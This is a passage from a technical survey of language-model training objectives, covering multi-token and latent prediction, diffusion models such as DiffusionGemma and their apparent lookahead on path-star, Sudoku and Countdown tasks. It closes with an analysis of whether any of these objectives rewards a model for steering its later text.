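| Future Summary Prediction | 8 billion | about double the computation | none |
| Latent Lookahead | 1 billion, fine-tuning only | one more run of the model per hidden-state step | one more run per step |
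| LightMTP | 1.5 billion | at most 1% more parameters | none |

### The next hidden state

Next-Latent Prediction adds a small network $f$ that predicts the hidden state at the next position:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t,\,x_{t+1}).$$

Training adds two terms to the ordinary next-token loss. One pulls the predicted state $\hat h_{t+1}$ towards the actual state $h_{t+1}$, and the other pulls the token probabilities computed from the predicted state towards those computed from the actual one. The method can apply the predictor $f$ repeatedly to predict states further ahead.

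This method also has a belief-state theorem. If every prediction is perfect, we can draw a token from $h_t$, use $f$ to update the state, and repeat until the end without consulting the earlier text. So $h_t$ must hold everything from that text that is relevant to the rest. In the ACA and BCB example, $f$ receives the same C after A as after B but has to produce two different states, which it can do only if the vectors for A and B differ.

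The network $f$ receives the true next token, as DeepSeek's multi-token modules do, but unlike them it has no attention and cannot read earlier positions. On path-star, $f$ is given the hidden state at node 12 and the next node, 25, and must produce the state that predicts 66. It has no access to the edge list, so the hidden state at 12 must already contain the connection from 25 to 66. This would explain why supplying the true token doesn't bring back the cheat.

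With the original set-up of 200,000 fixed graphs, the method solved nearly all graphs at every size tested, up to 7 arms with 7 nodes per path. The Belief State Transformer began to fail at the largest size.

The table shows how much the number of steps ahead that the model predicts matters on Countdown, a puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. It gives the percentage of problems solved for targets that were not in the training data.

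| Training | One step ahead | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel token heads | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| Next-Latent Prediction | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

Next-token training scored 33.1% and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation. The models seem to have detected too late that they could not reach the target, and to have written a false equation to get there. Next-Latent Prediction made this mistake less often. Its advantage is large when predicting one step ahead but nearly disappears at eight, so on this task it is mainly a more efficient way to learn what predicting tokens further ahead also teaches.

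On TinyStories, linear readouts predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better from its hidden states than from those of a next-token model. Its next-token accuracy did not fall, whereas parallel heads and the Belief State Transformer both made next-token prediction worse.

The benefit was small in ordinary language modelling. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, averaged 58.82% on eight tests with next-token training, 58.79% with the one-step version and 59.21% with the two-step version. Perplexity worsened from 10.52 with next-token training to 10.83 with the one-step version and 10.88 with the two-step version. The method was more useful for speculative decoding, where applying $f$ repeatedly to draft up to ten tokens made generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

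### A summary of the later text

Mahajan and colleagues tried two kinds of summary. The simpler one records which tokens appear within a window of later text, ignoring their order. On the path-star task, a model at node 12 must therefore predict that 66 and 18 will appear before it has seen 25. Models trained this way solved graphs with two arms of six or eight nodes, while models trained with next-token prediction or a single extra token head failed.

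The list works less well when most of the later text is unrelated. In a version of Sibling Discovery, each text strung together several independent families, with the children listed before their parent. For the second child, the useful information is the parent's name a few tokens later, and the other families are noise. The list sped up learning only when a text had six families or fewer.

For the other summary, Mahajan and colleagues trained a second language model to read text from right to left. Its hidden state at each point contains the information from the later text that helps predict the token before it. Training the main model to predict that hidden state sped up learning for every number of families tested.

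Neither summary guarantees a belief state. In the four-text language, the summary predicted after the first letter covers only the third letter. That letter is A half the time whether the text began with D or S, so the best prediction is the same in both cases. The Belief State Transformer and Next-Latent Prediction avoid this because each receives some of the true later text and has to predict the rest from it.

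The largest models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. In the table, "one extra token" means a single parallel head, and the summary comes from the right-to-left model. The scores are percentages. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions. On the other tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

| | Next token | One extra token | DeepSeek-style module | Summary |
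|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

Predicting a summary did best overall, but the results don't clearly show that longer lookahead was the reason. Multiple-choice questions don't require a long plan, and on HumanEval+, predicting one extra token helped just as much. In mathematics, where planning should matter, summary prediction did worse than next-token training on GSM8K, and its lead on MATH was within the margin of error. At 3 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-style module beat summary prediction on most tests.

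Covering more of the future did not always improve results. Extending the simple list from 12 to 100 tokens raised the GSM8K score from 69.9% to 71.4% but lowered the ARC-Easy score from 73.7% to 66.2%.

The right-to-left model was as large as the main one, so the method roughly doubled the training computation, and the next-token baseline was not given extra computation to match. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is reasonable when good text is scarcer than computing power. In a test with 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, all the methods that predicted later text did better on average than next-token training.

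### Hidden states as extra input

Latent Lookahead is the only one of the four methods that adds computation when the model generates text. Before writing a token, the model puts its last hidden state back into the context as if it were another token, and repeats this for $\tau$ steps. Training requires the first of these positions to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The positions can attend to each other in both directions, so a guess about a later token can correct an earlier guess. After the $\tau$ steps, the model writes only the next token.

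Noci and colleagues illustrate the idea with Sudoku. The first empty cell in a row could be 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row has to be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that writes the cells in order has to consider the later cell before writing the first one.

They trained two-layer transformers from scratch. Their main comparison was with pause tokens, dummy tokens that give a model the same extra space without predicting anything. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In ProsQA, the model has to identify which of two nodes in a graph a starting node connects to.

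| | Next token | Pause tokens | Latent Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement on 4×4 Sudoku, because a 32-layer next-token model reached only 80%. Training only the last of the fed-back positions also helped, but less than training them all. The datasets were small, with 1,800 training puzzles for 4×4 Sudoku.

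Adding the method to pretrained models by fine-tuning gave mixed results. The GSM8K accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 went from 38.0% to 39.0% with four steps and to 37.9% with six. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on GSM8K and didn't improve on Sudoku.

Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly. The Sudoku result fits poorly with this, because the Qwen model solved few of the puzzles and so had plenty of room to improve. It may instead be hard to teach a pretrained model to use its own hidden states as input. Pause tokens similarly help more when a model has them from the start of training.

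### Several hidden states at once

LightMTP's extra head reads the last hidden state and predicts states from a layer two thirds of the way up the same network. One version predicts only the state $k$ tokens later, and the other predicts all $k$ states through that one. The head isn't given the true tokens in between, so it has to anticipate them, but it also lacks the belief-state guarantee. In the four-text language, the same pair of states can be possible after D as after S, and the best prediction is then the same for both.

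Czinczoll and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown using their own models, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Next-token training solved 46.4% of problems with unseen targets, and LightMTP solved up to 56.7%. Simple linear heads that predicted tokens did slightly better, at 58.9%, but needed 75 million extra parameters, compared with 1.2 million for LightMTP. Future Summary Prediction averaged only 34.9% because two of its three runs became unstable.

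They also checked after each equation whether the target was still reachable with the remaining numbers. Models trained with LightMTP or token heads kept it reachable more often than next-token models did. This is better evidence of lookahead than the final score, since a model could also raise its score by making fewer arithmetic mistakes.

LightMTP barely changed scores on general language tests. In models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, next-token training averaged 40.4% across 22 tests, and the main LightMTP versions scored between 40.1% and 40.6%. Parallel token heads that each had a full layer scored 39.3%, and a DeepSeek-style module scored 35.8%. The module's score varied widely between runs and conflicts with DeepSeek's own results, so it may reflect how Czinczoll and colleagues reimplemented the method.

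The trade-off was measured as each method's loss of next-token accuracy divided by its gain in how well linear readouts could predict later tokens. LightMTP did best, with the lowest ratio. But an added term that made later tokens even easier to read from the hidden states also made general language performance worse. Storing more information about later text in a hidden state is therefore not always an improvement, at least at this size.

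### Good routes from an inconsistent map

A model can also get better at a task while its internal representation of the task stays wrong. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, from April 2026, calls one form of this a structural hallucination, in which the model gives some probability to an illegal move because that move leads towards the right later token. The same cause produces the false edges in Zhong and colleagues' one-layer model.

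The effect was small but grew with the number of tokens predicted, and a single illegal move is enough to make a route invalid. On a random graph of 100 nodes, in cases chosen because they had a tempting shortcut, next-token models gave legal moves a total probability of 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for four-token models.

The same study trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Compared with next-token training, four-token training raised the share of valid routes from 99.3% to 99.7%, and the share that stayed valid after random detours from 69.2% to 70.8%. Both changes are close to the measurement error. Four-token training did worse, by a larger margin, on a test of how accurately a model separates situations that allow different continuations, such as being at two different junctions. It scored 0.298, compared with 0.357 for next-token training and 1 for a perfect map.

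*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a similar mismatch on random taxi routes. Parallel token heads raised success after detours from 85% to 95%. But when two routes led to the same junction with the same destination, the model with these heads continued both in the same way in only 64% of cases, compared with 65% for next-token training. Next-Latent Prediction also reached 95% after detours and gave matching continuations in 71% of cases, which is better but still far from what a consistent map would produce.

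As a remedy, the April study added a loss that pulls each multi-token prediction towards the model's actual later hidden state. This reduced illegal shortcuts on the graphs, though not to the level of next-token training. In Manhattan, it raised the four-token model's score for separating situations from 0.298 to 0.327, but lowered the eight-token model's from 0.293 to 0.285. All of these tests use graphs with exact rules. No one has measured whether multi-token training causes comparable errors in ordinary text, where illegal continuations are much harder to identify.

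## Do diffusion language models look ahead, or choose an easier order?

Most of the methods discussed so far change what a model learns, but the model still writes from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text and generates by filling in or revising many positions over several steps, so it can write the end of an answer before the beginning. This gives it two ways to solve a task like path-star. It can look ahead by computing the later nodes before it writes the first one, or it can write the later nodes first and then read them, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did when they wrote the path in reverse. The second method needs almost no lookahead, and small diffusion models mostly used it in the most careful comparison so far.

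### Masking and restoring

Most diffusion language models corrupt text with masks. For each training text, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a masking rate $\rho$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask, independently, with probability $\rho$.
3. Have the model predict the original token at every mask, using the visible tokens on both sides.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* gives the loss. If $\tilde x$ is the masked text and $M$ is the set of masked positions, it is

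$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{i\in M} -\log p(x_i \mid \tilde x)\right].$$

Dividing by $\rho$ gives light and heavy masking about the same total weight. In a 100-token text, a masking rate of 0.1 leaves about 10 predictions, each weighted by 10, while a rate of 0.9 leaves about 90, each weighted by about 1.1.

To generate an answer, the program places a row of masks after the prompt and runs the model, which predicts a token for every mask. The program keeps some of these predictions, usually the ones the model is most confident about, and runs the model again on the partly filled text. Keeping several tokens per run is faster than keeping one, but the model predicts them separately, so they can clash, as in "San Angeles".

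Two methods from earlier sections are special cases of masked diffusion. A model that always fills the leftmost mask first writes like an autoregressive one. Training with the whole answer masked is essentially teacherless training, as Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Autoregression*.

Some models replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masks. Others turn the tokens into lists of numbers and add continuous noise, as image generators do. Dieleman (2026) writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that research on continuous models almost stopped after 2023, when one study found them 64 times less efficient to train than next-token predictors, but that it revived in 2026. The planning experiments below all use discrete tokens.

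### Training on every order

Random masking amounts to training on every possible prediction order, as Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Factorization Curse*. Take a text of $T$ tokens, put its positions in a random order $\sigma$, and reveal the tokens one at a time in that order. Averaged over all orders, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p\big(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\big)\right].$$

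At each stage the model receives a random part of the text, and every hidden token is equally likely to be revealed next. Masked training uses the same prediction problem but scores all the hidden tokens at once. With the right weights, the two losses have the same average.

Changing the prediction order doesn't change the ideal model. In the accountant example, the left-to-right losses on "a bookkeeper" add up to 1.61. The total is the same in the opposite order. The loss on "bookkeeper" is 1.61, and the loss on "a" is 0 because "a" always comes before "bookkeeper". So a perfect masked model that writes one token at a time produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as a perfect next-token model.

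However, the two kinds of training give a model different practice. In the earlier path-star example, the answer is 12, 25, 66, 18, and the query already gives 12 and 18. In half of all orders, the model predicts 66 before 25. It then has to find 66 by one backward lookup from 18, and it can find 25 by one more from 66. In the other half, it has to find 25 first, which requires doing both lookups at once. It can then use the Clever Hans cheat to get 66. Next-token training includes only this second case. Kitouni and colleagues tested random-rate masking on a two-arm star graph, where it reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for next-token training.

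This work focused mainly on facts. A next-token model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may be unable to answer "What is the capital of France?", because it has never had to predict "Paris" from "France". In a test with artificial key-value pairs, next-token models always retrieved the value from the key but never the key from the value. Models trained with random-rate masking did both perfectly.

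On questions drawn from Wikipedia, masking helped less. With models of 100 million parameters, it raised accuracy on backward questions from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered accuracy on forward ones from 14% to 11%. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is much harder to learn. In next-token training on a text of 20 tokens, the model predicts each token only from the full sequence of tokens before it. With random masking, it can have to predict the same token from any of $2^{19}$ contexts, or about half a million, and many of these contain little information about the token.

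### DiffusionGemma

Diffusion language models are now large enough to compare with autoregressive ones. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, list LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that started as an autoregressive model and was trained on another 580 billion tokens.

In June 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma, which it made by converting the autoregressive model Gemma 4. Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the conversion used fewer than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

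DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens. In every run, the model predicts all 256 positions, and the program keeps the most certain predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. A kept prediction can still change in a later run, which is the advantage of random tokens over masks. A block takes about 12 runs on average. As *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes, the program then adds the finished block to the prompt, where it never changes again, and starts a new one.

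The model can therefore choose the order of tokens only within a block. On seven benchmarks, its answers, including reasoning, averaged about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 16 blocks, which it wrote from left to right.

This design lets DiffusionGemma generate about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user on one H100 graphics processor, nearly five times as many as Gemma 4 with multi-token drafting. The advantage disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), the model's announcement, says that the model's output is worse than standard Gemma 4's and recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

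DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time from left to right, so the same weights can be tested both ways. All scores below are percentages from runs in which the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
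| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

DiffusionGemma scored higher writing left to right than in diffusion mode on 19 of the report's 20 tests. Order may not explain the whole difference, because in diffusion mode the model also wrote about 20 tokens per run and gave shorter answers. The comparison with Gemma 4 is more relevant to lookahead. Even writing left to right, DiffusionGemma scored below Gemma 4 on every test, though its scores might have improved if learning to fill in whole blocks had taught it to look further ahead. But the conversion was short and aimed at speed, so it may have damaged other abilities by more than any lookahead could add.

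Within a block, later text can clearly influence earlier text. In the report's example, a prompt asks for the value of $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. With reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 in the next run and settled on −25 within five runs, while it developed the reasoning later in the block. It could correct the answer without doing all the arithmetic in advance because it worked on the reasoning before the answer was final.

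O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say Sudoku is hard for autoregressive models because each token depends on later ones. DiffusionGemma solved none of the technical report's Sudoku puzzles at first, but solved 84.4% after the team fine-tuned it on more puzzles. Access to context on both sides of a blank was therefore not enough without fine-tuning on the task. The report doesn't give a score for Gemma 4 after the same fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the diffusion method helped.

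### Puzzles with no fixed easy order

Much of the interest in diffusion models for planning began with experiments in 2024 by Ye and colleagues, who built a path-finding task in which one false path branches off the correct one at a random point. Choosing the right path gets harder the further past the branch the model has to look to see which one leads to the goal. The task is symmetric, so writing the path in reverse only moves the difficulty to the other end.

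The transformers had 6 million parameters and were trained on 50,000 examples. The next-token model could choose correctly only when the answer was at most one step away, and otherwise barely did better than guessing. The reversed model had the same problem in the other direction. Teacherless training produced illegal paths. The diffusion model chose correctly at every distance.

More data helped the next-token models, but the amount they needed grew exponentially with the distance. On the original 50,000 examples, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed at some distances, while a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama succeeded at all of them.

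Ye and colleagues then gave extra weight to the tokens that the diffusion model predicted poorly. This version solved 91.5% of Countdown problems and 100% of Sudoku puzzles, while autoregressive models solved 45.8% and 20.7%. It filled in the easiest positions first when generating.

That choice of order may matter a lot in both puzzles. In one of their Countdown examples, the numbers are 97, 38, 3 and 17, the target is 14, and the solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 / 3 = 14. A left-to-right model has to generate 97 − 38 first, whereas a diffusion model can start with the final 14, which the prompt gives, and work backwards. In Sudoku, a diffusion model can start with a cell that has only one possible digit.

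According to *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025), training on random masks makes a model learn many orders that are harder than left to right, but lets it pick a good order for each text at generation time. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper and work by Ye and colleagues as evidence that a free choice of order helps with two kinds of logic puzzle, Sudoku and zebra puzzles. A model could gain this advantage without looking further ahead than an autoregressive one, just by putting off the hard tokens until they have become easy.

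### From the goal to the start

Trainin and colleagues tested which of these happens on path-star. Their next-token models, described earlier, learned the task when the loss covered the text of the graph. They trained diffusion models with the same 12-layer transformer, optimiser and loss coverage. The diffusion models differed in attending in both directions rather than one, and in how they trained and generated. Each model trained on up to 50 million graphs and counted as having learned the task once it got more than 95% of whole paths right in each of ten consecutive checks.

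Both kinds of model could learn the task perfectly, but as the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose much more slowly for the diffusion models. They did much better at every model size.

Trainin and colleagues recorded the order in which the diffusion models filled in the path, one node per run, on 20,000 test graphs. The models worked from the goal back to the start, which in the example graph means writing 66 before 25. In this order, each step is a single lookup. Nobody specified the order. The program filled in the most confident prediction each time, and the node next to a known one is the easiest to predict.

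To check that this explained the difference in data, they changed what the models had to predict:

| Task | What makes it easy or hard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path, start to goal | Diffusion models can work backwards, next-token models can't | Diffusion models need far fewer examples |
| Whole path, goal to start | Every step is one lookup for both | Both need about the same number |
| Whole path with the first step given | Every step is one lookup for both | Both need about the same number |
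| First step only | Neither can write the later nodes first | Both need about the same number |

In the last row, the diffusion model has no later nodes to fill in, so it has to find the first step in one go, and its advantage disappears. This also rules out the simpler explanation that diffusion models do better because they can read the list of edges in both directions. They could still do that here, but they needed no fewer examples.

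The training curves fit the same account. The next-token models improved in two jumps and the diffusion models in one, which came at the same point as the next-token models' first. At that point both had apparently learned to follow single edges, which was all the diffusion models needed. The next-token models' hidden states also contained much more information than the diffusion models' did about how far each node was from the centre, which a model would need if it had to trace a whole arm before writing anything.

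The diffusion models could do more than work backwards. Trainin and colleagues joined two star graphs so that there was a difficult choice next to both the start and the goal, and gave the model a node in the middle of the correct path. The model filled in the path from that node in both directions. An autoregressive model can't do this because it generates every text in the same order.

### When the order isn't free

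An easy order is useful only if the model can follow it, and faster generation makes that harder. On graphs with two arms and 20 nodes per path, Trainin and colleagues' diffusion model got almost every node right when it filled in one or two per run. Average accuracy per position fell to 0.76 at four nodes per run and 0.36 at eight. At four, nodes in the middle of the path were right 45–50% of the time, about as often as if the model had picked an arm at random and followed it. At eight, they were right only about 4% of the time.

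The model had learned to take single steps reliably. To fill in eight nodes at once, it has to work out the node eight steps from the goal without having written the seven in between. A next-token model has to do the same kind of hidden computation on the path-star task.

DiffusionGemma writes about 20 tokens per run without such a collapse, but only after a second stage of training. After the first stage, it needed up to 192 runs per block for its best results, and it often repeated itself when limited to 48. The second stage rewarded good answers and trained the model to reach them in fewer runs. Ordinary text also contains many tokens that are easy to predict together. The model used fewer runs per block on HumanEval than on the harder LiveCodeBench problems.

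Writing in blocks also restricts the order. Trainin and colleagues had a diffusion model write a path of ten nodes as two blocks of five. In the first block, the model worked forwards from the start. In the second, it started at the goal and worked mostly backwards. The query named the goal from the beginning, but during the first block the model had no positions in which to write the nodes next to the goal. The researchers report the order but not the accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether the model still chose the right arm.

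The same limit applies to DiffusionGemma. If an early decision depends on something more than 256 tokens later, the model can't write the later part first. It has to look ahead, write out a plan, or guess, as an autoregressive model does.

### Practice or working space

Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut rather than learning to look ahead. This is a convincing description of how the models generated their answers, but it is less clear that training on whole paths taught them nothing about finding the first step unaided.

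The later nodes help a diffusion model in two ways. During generation, the model can write 66 first and then use it to find 25. During training, learning to find 66 from the goal is part of learning to find 25. Trainin and colleagues removed both kinds of help when they trained the models on the first step alone, and the loss of either could explain why the advantage disappeared. The help during training can be enough by itself, since Huang and colleagues' multi-token models, which had later nodes as extra training targets, chose the correct first step even though they wrote the path from left to right.

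Ye and colleagues have some evidence that practice helps diffusion models too. They measured a diffusion model's loss on a choice that required planning three steps ahead, with all the later tokens masked so that it saw the same part of the path as a next-token model. Its loss was still well below the next-token model's, so it had become better at the hard prediction itself, not only at avoiding it. This result is for one planning distance on one small task, and the diffusion model could do extra computation at the masked positions, so its advantage may not have come from practice alone.

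Trainin and colleagues also found that when their model had to fill in four or eight nodes at once, it began predicting some from the start of the path as well as from the goal. They infer that the model had learned some lookahead of more than one step, but that this ability was fragile.

Choosing an easier order can't readily explain every success of diffusion training. Small diffusion models also beat models trained on next-token prediction on Nagarajan and colleagues' open-ended tasks, most of which have no order that is easier than the others.

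A direct test would train a diffusion model on whole paths and then make it fill in the first node before the others. If it needed no more training examples than when it chose its own order, training on many orders would have taught it real lookahead. If it could only guess the first node, its advantage would come entirely from the order. The block experiment is close to this test and lacks only a measurement of first-node accuracy.

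### Free order in mathematics and code

Trainin and colleagues also compared finished models on three planning benchmarks. DiffusionGemma and Dream did better than three autoregressive models, including Gemma 4, on Countdown and Sudoku. On the third benchmark, planning a trip between cities, DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because its answers were not in the format the scoring program required.

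These models differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and how they generate text, and only some were trained in written reasoning. Trainin and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as causal. The puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku, are ones diffusion models had already done well on, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of planning.

Ni and colleagues provide the best evidence on order for ordinary mathematics and programming, because they compared different orders within the same diffusion models (two versions of LLaDA and one of Dream). In one condition, the model filled in its most confident predictions first within blocks of 32 tokens. In the other, it wrote strictly from left to right. The model filled in one token per run in both conditions, so speed was not a factor.

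With a single attempt per problem, free order did about as well as left to right, and in many cases better, but left to right solved more problems when many attempts were allowed. After 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems (about 35) only when generating left to right, and 0.6% (one problem) only in free order. Larger blocks, which give the model more freedom to choose the order, made the results steadily worse.

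Ni and colleagues traced this to the words the model put off. In free order, it tended to skip "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" and fill them in later. These words often mark a point where the reasoning could go several ways. A left-to-right model has to pick one there, and its choice varies between attempts. A free-order model fills in the easier text further on first, and by the time it returns, only one connecting word fits. Always filling the easiest blank is a short-sighted way to choose an order, because it can fix the conclusion before the model has explored the alternatives.

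This is a loss of variety more than of accuracy, and it matters most for reinforcement learning, where a model can learn only from correct solutions it sometimes produces. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA by reinforcement learning with left-to-right generation only, and it reached 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH-500. The best free-order method they reran under the same conditions reached 86.9% and 41.8%. After this training, the model could still fill in several tokens at once.

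Training a model to fill in tokens in any order can also make a task harder to learn. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* trained small models to infer a linear rule from a series of examples in the prompt. Next-token models learned this reliably and models trained with random masking did not, though the masked models were better at Sudoku. On path-finding, the masked models' results varied widely between training runs. When the models had to write from left to right within each block but could still choose the order of the blocks, they learned the linear rule reliably and kept most of the advantage on Sudoku.

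Some researchers combine the two approaches by having an autoregressive model do the planning. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) improves a diffusion model's reasoning by giving it a plain-language plan written by a separate autoregressive model. A diffusion model that already planned well should gain little from such a plan, so the improvement suggests that being able to fill in text in any order doesn't replace working out the main steps first. It doesn't show that diffusion models are worse at planning than autoregressive models, because the plan also brings in a second model's knowledge and computation, and a written plan can help autoregressive models too.

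## Do any of these objectives reward a model for steering later text?

The objectives described so far change how much practice a model gets at predicting later text, or the order in which it writes. A steering incentive is a reward for choosing an output because of its effect on what comes later. The pretraining objectives don't create this incentive, because the later text is fixed before the model outputs anything, but training that scores text the model has written itself does.

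### The test

An objective can reward a model for steering later text only if changing the model's output at one position would change the inputs or targets on which the model is later scored.

This is an informal version of a test that researchers apply to diagrams of cause and effect. An objective rewards steering only if the model's output affects the later text and the later text affects the model's score. On the first link, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states that a decision can cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, only if a path in the diagram leads from the decision to the outcome. On the second, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) states that an agent can gain from a change to a variable only if a path leads from that variable to the agent's score. Under teacher forcing, the later text affects the loss, but the model's output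 doesn't affect the later text.

The diagrams show only where an incentive is possible. When both links exist, whether steering improves the model's score on the objective depends on the numerical values involved, and whether the model learns to steer depends on the training method.

### An easy continuation and a hard one

Suppose half of all texts begin with A and half with B. A is always followed by the same token, and B by one of four other tokens, all equally likely.

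A model that predicts the true probabilities gives A and B 0.5 each, so its loss on the first token is ln 2, or 0.693. Its loss on the second token is 0 after A and ln 4, or 1.386, after B, for an average of 0.693. The total is 1.386 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

A model that steered towards easy text would favour A. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, its average loss on the first token becomes

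$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.1 = 1.204.$$

The loss on the second token stays at 0.693, because half of the training texts still begin with B and teacher forcing supplies that B as context. The total loss rises by 0.511, to 1.897.

Now add a second head that predicts the token after next. Before the first token appears, A's continuation has a probability of 1/2 and each of B's has 1/8, so the head's best possible loss is

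$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 8 = 1.386,$$

whatever the first head predicts. (It equals the honest total above because in this language the second token reveals the first.) If the two heads share a network that is too small, the first head may become less accurate, but favouring A would not help the second head at all.

### Why a longer horizon doesn't change the best prediction

A LessWrong commenter made the general argument in terms of proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper. The best next-token prediction and the best prediction of the next ten tokens come from the same true distribution, so training on more tokens at once gives an ideal model no reason to change its prediction of the first one.

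The argument applies only to the best possible model, so it does not rule out cross-token trade-offs in a model with limited capacity. It also assumes that the model's predictions do not change the true distribution.

Scheduled sampling breaks the second assumption. To prepare models for reading their own output, it sometimes replaces an earlier token with one the model has sampled, but keeps the real next token as the target. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the resulting loss is improper. In the A and B language, the model may sample A for a text that really began with B, and then have to predict one of B's continuations after A. If training replaces every first token this way, the best model ignores the first token when it predicts the second, and half of the pairs it generates are mismatched. This distorts what the model learns but doesn't make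 it prefer easy text, since the best first prediction is still 0.5 each for A and B.

### The pretraining objectives

In multi-token prediction, every target comes from the training text. The sequential modules in DeepSeek's design also take tokens from that text as input, so the main head's predictions don't affect what they receive. The dummy tokens in teacherless training are the same whatever the model predicts, and the Belief State Transformer's prefixes and suffixes come from the training text.

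In masked diffusion, the visible tokens and the targets both come from the real text, whatever order the model predicts them in.

Energy-based training draws samples from the model to estimate the gradient of the likelihood of real text, but it still minimizes a proper loss on a fixed set of texts.

Losses for predicting hidden states are less clear-cut, because the model computes the target itself. In Next-Latent Prediction and LightMTP, the target is a later hidden state. If gradients reached that target, the model could reduce this part of the loss by making its hidden states more predictable, though the ordinary next-token loss would limit this. This would steer the model's internal states without changing the text that produces them.

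| Objective | Lookahead | Cross-token trade-off | Incentive to steer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Rewarded when it helps predict the next token | Yes, but small where researchers have measured it | None |
| Multi-token, parallel heads | Rewarded directly for the next few tokens | Yes, often larger, because one hidden state has to serve several predictions | None |
| Multi-token, sequential modules | Rewarded less directly, because the modules read the true tokens in between | Yes | None |
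| Teacherless training | Rewarded for the whole answer | Possible, because the positions share a network | None |
| Belief State Transformer | Rewarded across the gap between prefix and suffix | Yes, because one state serves both heads | None |
| Latent Lookahead | Rewarded directly for the next few tokens | Yes, because gradients run through the hidden states it reuses | None |
| Masked diffusion | Depends on which tokens are masked | Possible, because one network learns many prediction problems | None |
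| Reinforcement learning on the model's own text | Rewarded when it raises the final reward | Yes | Yes |

### A shared encoder with two predictors

A toy model from a discussion on the Alignment Forum shows how training can reward preparation for later predictions without rewarding steering. The data are triplets $(x, y, z)$. An encoder $f$ reads $x$, and two predictors use its output:

$$\hat y = g_1(f(x)), \qquad \hat z = g_2(f(x),\, y).$$

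The second predictor receives the true $y$, as in teacher forcing. The loss on $y$ trains $f$ and $g_1$, and the loss on $z$ trains $f$ and $g_2$.

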